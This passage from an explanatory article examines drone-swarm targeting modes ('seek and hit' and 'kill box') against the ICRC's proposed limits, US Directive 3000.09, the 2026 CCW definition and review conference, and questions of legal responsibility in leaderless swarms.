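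The study has serious limits as evidence about strikes. It had only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an average from a model instead of measuring visual workload. This matters because approving a target mostly involves looking closely at video. One commander reported feeling "red lined" when the software couldn't be trusted to choose vehicles and a wrong choice might have endangered the safety crew. Approving strikes one by one would probably be more like that than like calling plays.

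The exercise didn't test such approvals. Printed tags stood in for hostile fighters and non-combatants, and the robots read the tags with their cameras and looked them up in a table. The commanders never had to decide whether a blurred figure on a screen was a soldier.

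## How do his statements compare with the international debate on autonomous weapons?

Seek and hit would satisfy most of what governments and the Red Cross have proposed, because a person chooses each target. A kill box involves an autonomous weapon system under both the American definition and the one states agreed on in September 2026. That doesn't make it illegal, since no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In November, states put off deciding whether to have one.

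### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The British disarmament group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The following year, states began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. People who disagreed about whether to ban any autonomous weapons could still agree that humans should keep meaningful control. This helped the phrase spread but left its meaning unsettled.

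In *Whose Decision Was It?* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Burak Oktenli explains that Richard Moyes, who leads Article 36, thinks human decisions stop being meaningful when nobody knows how a system reached its decision, where its information came from or how current that information was. The same concern applies to the officer who approves a kill box, because the officer's information gets older while the drones fly there.

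Governments disagree about how much human control to require and when. In September 2025 delegates were still debating the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). A year later, Türkiye said that such wording created no new legal standard and didn't require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, Türkiye also accepted autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand.

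This reading would support Kupriienko's position, since he says his drones work within priorities that people set in advance. But Türkiye's examples were self-protection and navigation, which are very different from attacking vehicles that nobody has looked at.

### What the main standards require

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. It would allow others within limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the scale of use. It also wants armies to keep these weapons away from civilians and have them supervised by a person who can intervene and switch them off in time. The CCW's expert group also concluded in 2023 that states should limit target types and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal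 autonomous weapons systems*.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed restricting autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and military radars. It contrasts these with a civilian bus, which may become a legitimate target while an army uses it to move soldiers but could be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon finds it. The ICRC also finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous attacks on people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law, partly because soldiers may be wounded or surrendering.

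The US Department of Defense requires less human control. Its Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, says commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't mean that a person has to approve every strike. In August 2026, Small Wars Journal described the directive as still governing such weapons and noted that it leaves some doubt about what is "appropriate", especially under jamming.

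Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quotes the directive, which defines autonomous weapon systems in the usual way, as weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

The newest international text is a report that the CCW's expert group adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes its definition, which covers combinations of weapons and other technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life, without intervention by an operator. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the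 text also requires control and human judgement, and that people must be able to understand how such a weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

The draft the ICRC reviewed in August would also have prohibited using these weapons where people cannot anticipate and limit their effects. It lacked a ban on targeting people and the restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature, so the ICRC asked for both.

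None of this is binding. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that in den Bosch dropped one paragraph in the last week of talks because some delegations would not accept the word "shall", which sounded like treaty language. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also found the report weaker than the progress made in the talks, but thought it was enough to start negotiating a treaty.

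### The November 2026 conference

Those negotiations did not follow. At the CCW review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, states agreed to spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument". They will decide whether it should be binding only after drafting it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led the push for a binding agreement. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. But the CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal, and the United States and Russia opposed this one. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that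 Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International saw it as putting the problem off for two more years.

The newest UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons won the support of 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. No single state can block a General Assembly resolution. Such resolutions also don't bind states, so a government can vote for one without accepting any limits on its own weapons, which means that not all 163 states support a treaty.

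### Is existing law enough?

Supporters of a treaty argue that governments wrote the laws of war for decisions made by people and did not foresee machines choosing targets. Austria adds that without common rules, each country will interpret these laws in its own way. The ICRC also fears that autonomous weapons that target people will spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

Russia says existing law fully covers weapons that use AI, and that it has seen no convincing argument for further restrictions. It told the September meeting that such weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The United States prefers voluntary norms. In Small Wars Journal, Gerald Mako argues against a total ban because adversaries may ignore it, and recommends international standards for testing and accountability instead.

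Both sides accept that the laws of war apply, so the dispute is largely about whether those laws are specific enough. A commander must do everything feasible to check that a target is military, but legal experts disagree about whether this check must be finished before an autonomous weapon is launched. If they can't settle this, an officer planning a kill box can't be expected to know the answer. That seems a good argument for clearer rules, though not necessarily for a ban. Russia prefers to leave the forms of control to each state, which would let every army interpret the requirement in its own favour.

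Kupriienko's remarks about officers and responsibility concern how an army should use these weapons and aren't a position on a treaty. They are consistent with existing law, but someone could hold the same views and still want binding limits on what the weapons can target or where they can be used.

### How the two missions measure up

Seek and hit matches the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, since the operator marks each target and the software only picks the drone. It also avoids much of the ICRC's objection to autonomous attacks on people, because an operator with a clear picture can see whether a soldier is wounded or surrendering before marking them.

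The CCW definition could still cover the equipment. On the last day of talks, in den Bosch told delegates that a system's capabilities matter, not the purpose its makers intended. If the same drones and software can also fly a kill box mission, they might count as a lethal autonomous weapon system even in an army that only used seek and hit. Such an army would have good reason to ask Swarmer for a version without the kill box function.

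Swarms also make it harder to tell which components count as part of the weapon. The CCW text refers to components "operating together", and in EJIL: Talk!, Aurel Sari points out that which component finds a target and which one attacks it may change with circumstances. A reconnaissance drone with no explosives could therefore count as part of the weapon and might need a legal review.

A kill box falls within both definitions because the officer names a category, such as tanks, and the drones choose the individual tanks. In den Bosch addressed almost exactly this case. He said that personnel who have themselves identified a particular enemy formation have chosen a specific group of targets, but that a system remains within the definition if they name only a class and it works out which objects to attack. An earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), also kept a system within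 the definition when an operator had set the parameters of the target. So the "predefined priorities" that Kupriienko mentions would not take a kill box outside the definition.

The ICRC's limits are a more useful test, because they separate better kill boxes from worse ones.

| What the ICRC asks for | Kupriienko's kill box |
|---|---|
| Only objects that are military by nature | Met if the order is to hit tanks; not met if it is to hit all vehicles |
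| No targeting of people | The targets are vehicles, though people are usually inside them |
| A limited area | 25 hectares, if navigation keeps the drones inside |
| A limited duration | He gives no time limit |
| A limited scale | Five drones with ten payloads |
| No civilians present | An officer vouches for this before launch |
| Supervision and a way to switch it off | A stop button, which needs a working radio link |

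The kill box limits area and scale fairly well. An army could easily improve it by adding a time limit and ordering attacks only on tanks, as in the version Kupriienko described in April 2026. Jamming makes supervision much harder to improve. Kupriienko said soldiers most wanted a drone that would find and strike whoever was out there. Such a drone would violate the proposed ban on targeting people, however small the area.

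The Pentagon's rule is more permissive. American reviewers could accept a kill box if they thought an officer's approval of the area was an appropriate level of judgment for that mission.

### The artillery comparison in law

Kupriienko's comparison with artillery is right about who has to obey the law. Oktenli likewise argues that a commander who uses a drone swarm must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, just like one who orders an artillery strike, even if software does the searching.

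The comparison with artillery is weaker on what the officer can check. An artillery officer usually aims at something that someone has already located, though armies sometimes target the ground itself, for example to stop the enemy from using a crossing. In a kill box, the ground is only the area where the drones look for targets.

Sari argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the particular person or object the weapon will hit. Nobody knows which one that is when an autonomous weapon is launched, so people can't finish verifying it then. On this view, the officer's assurance is necessary but not sufficient, and some of the checking has to happen during the flight, which only the software can do in a kill box.

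According to Sari, the ICRC would require the operator to complete the check before launch. An officer could do that for a kill box only if certain that anything there matching the description was a lawful target. This might be realistic for tanks on a strip of land between two armies, but hardly for all vehicles around a village.

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended American warships since 1980, is a closer precedent than artillery. It can find and shoot at incoming missiles and aircraft by itself. Navies have used weapons like this mainly against objects that are military by nature, in places with few civilians. The airborne kill box that Kupriienko described in 2024 for fights between drones is fairly similar to this use, but the version for ground vehicles is not, because farmers and ambulance crews also use roads.

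### Who is responsible in a swarm without a leader?

Oktenli describes three ways a swarm can reach a decision. In a small group, each drone may attack only when it meets its own targeting threshold, and humans give explicit confirmations that investigators can trace. A large operation may instead measure success for the whole group and accept the loss of many drones, so no single drone's conduct shows whether the operation was lawful. Or one lead drone may coordinate the others, which makes the decision easy to locate but lets anyone who deceives the lead drone mislead all the others.

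Kupriienko's swarms have no leader and don't fit neatly into either of the other two models. In his example, jamming cuts off two drones, and the one with the better chance of hitting the tank attacks. This is closest to the group model, because only the drones' shared rule explains why that one attacked.

Even so, the person who chose the tank remains responsible for the decision to attack it. If the same drones hit a tractor in a kill box, investigators would find nobody who had chosen the tractor. When a person approves a target therefore matters more for responsibility than whether the swarm has a leader. Oktenli's opening example, Ukraine's attack on Russian airbases with roughly 100 drones in June 2025, supports this. The operation was a group effort, but each drone reportedly had its own pilot.

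Oktenli wants lawyers to examine these choices before a swarm flies, because a commander "cannot retroactively locate a human decision that the architecture never required". Reviewers should be able to identify where human judgment is exercised in each mode of operation. Swarmer would then have to state whether drones that lose contact during seek and hit may attack a vehicle that nobody has marked.

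Good records would also help, since they could show which sensors agreed, how confident the system was and when it selected a target. But Oktenli warns that an enemy could slowly feed a swarm false information while its records still looked orderly.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research's *The Advent of Robotic Swarms Will Further Complicate Multilateral Negotiations* (2020) called for a review of the traditional understanding of "human control". For a leaderless swarm, control probably has to mean deciding what the drones may attack, where and for how long, and what they should do if they lose contact. Kupriienko already thinks of control in much this way. But "destroy the tank I marked" and "hit all the vehicles" are both goals, and only the first requires someone to have looked at the target.

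### Ukraine's position and the Chasiv Yar report

According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine officially fields no weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. It takes part in the CCW talks, has supported resolutions that emphasise the role of humans, and prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of intercepting a target. The prohibition is hard to reconcile with practice, since Ukrainian drones widely use automatic guidance for the last stretch of an attack. It may apply only to the choice of target, or the article may describe it imprecisely. A kill box would also conflict with the official position, unless Kyiv counts an officer's approval of the area as human involvement.

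The attack that the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy says took place near the eastern town of Chasiv Yar would conflict with it much more clearly. According to the account, which became public on 10 June 2026, around mid-2024 ten drones cut their own communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers. Kyiv has not confirmed this, and the article does not name Swarmer.

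If the account is true, the attack would have broken two of the ICRC's proposed rules, because the drones targeted people and nobody could have called them off. Activists told ABC News that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread. Such claims are hard to check because a drone without a link may leave no video or operator's log. Inspectors enforcing a treaty would have the same problem, because one drone could fly either of Kupriienko's missions and look the same from the ground.
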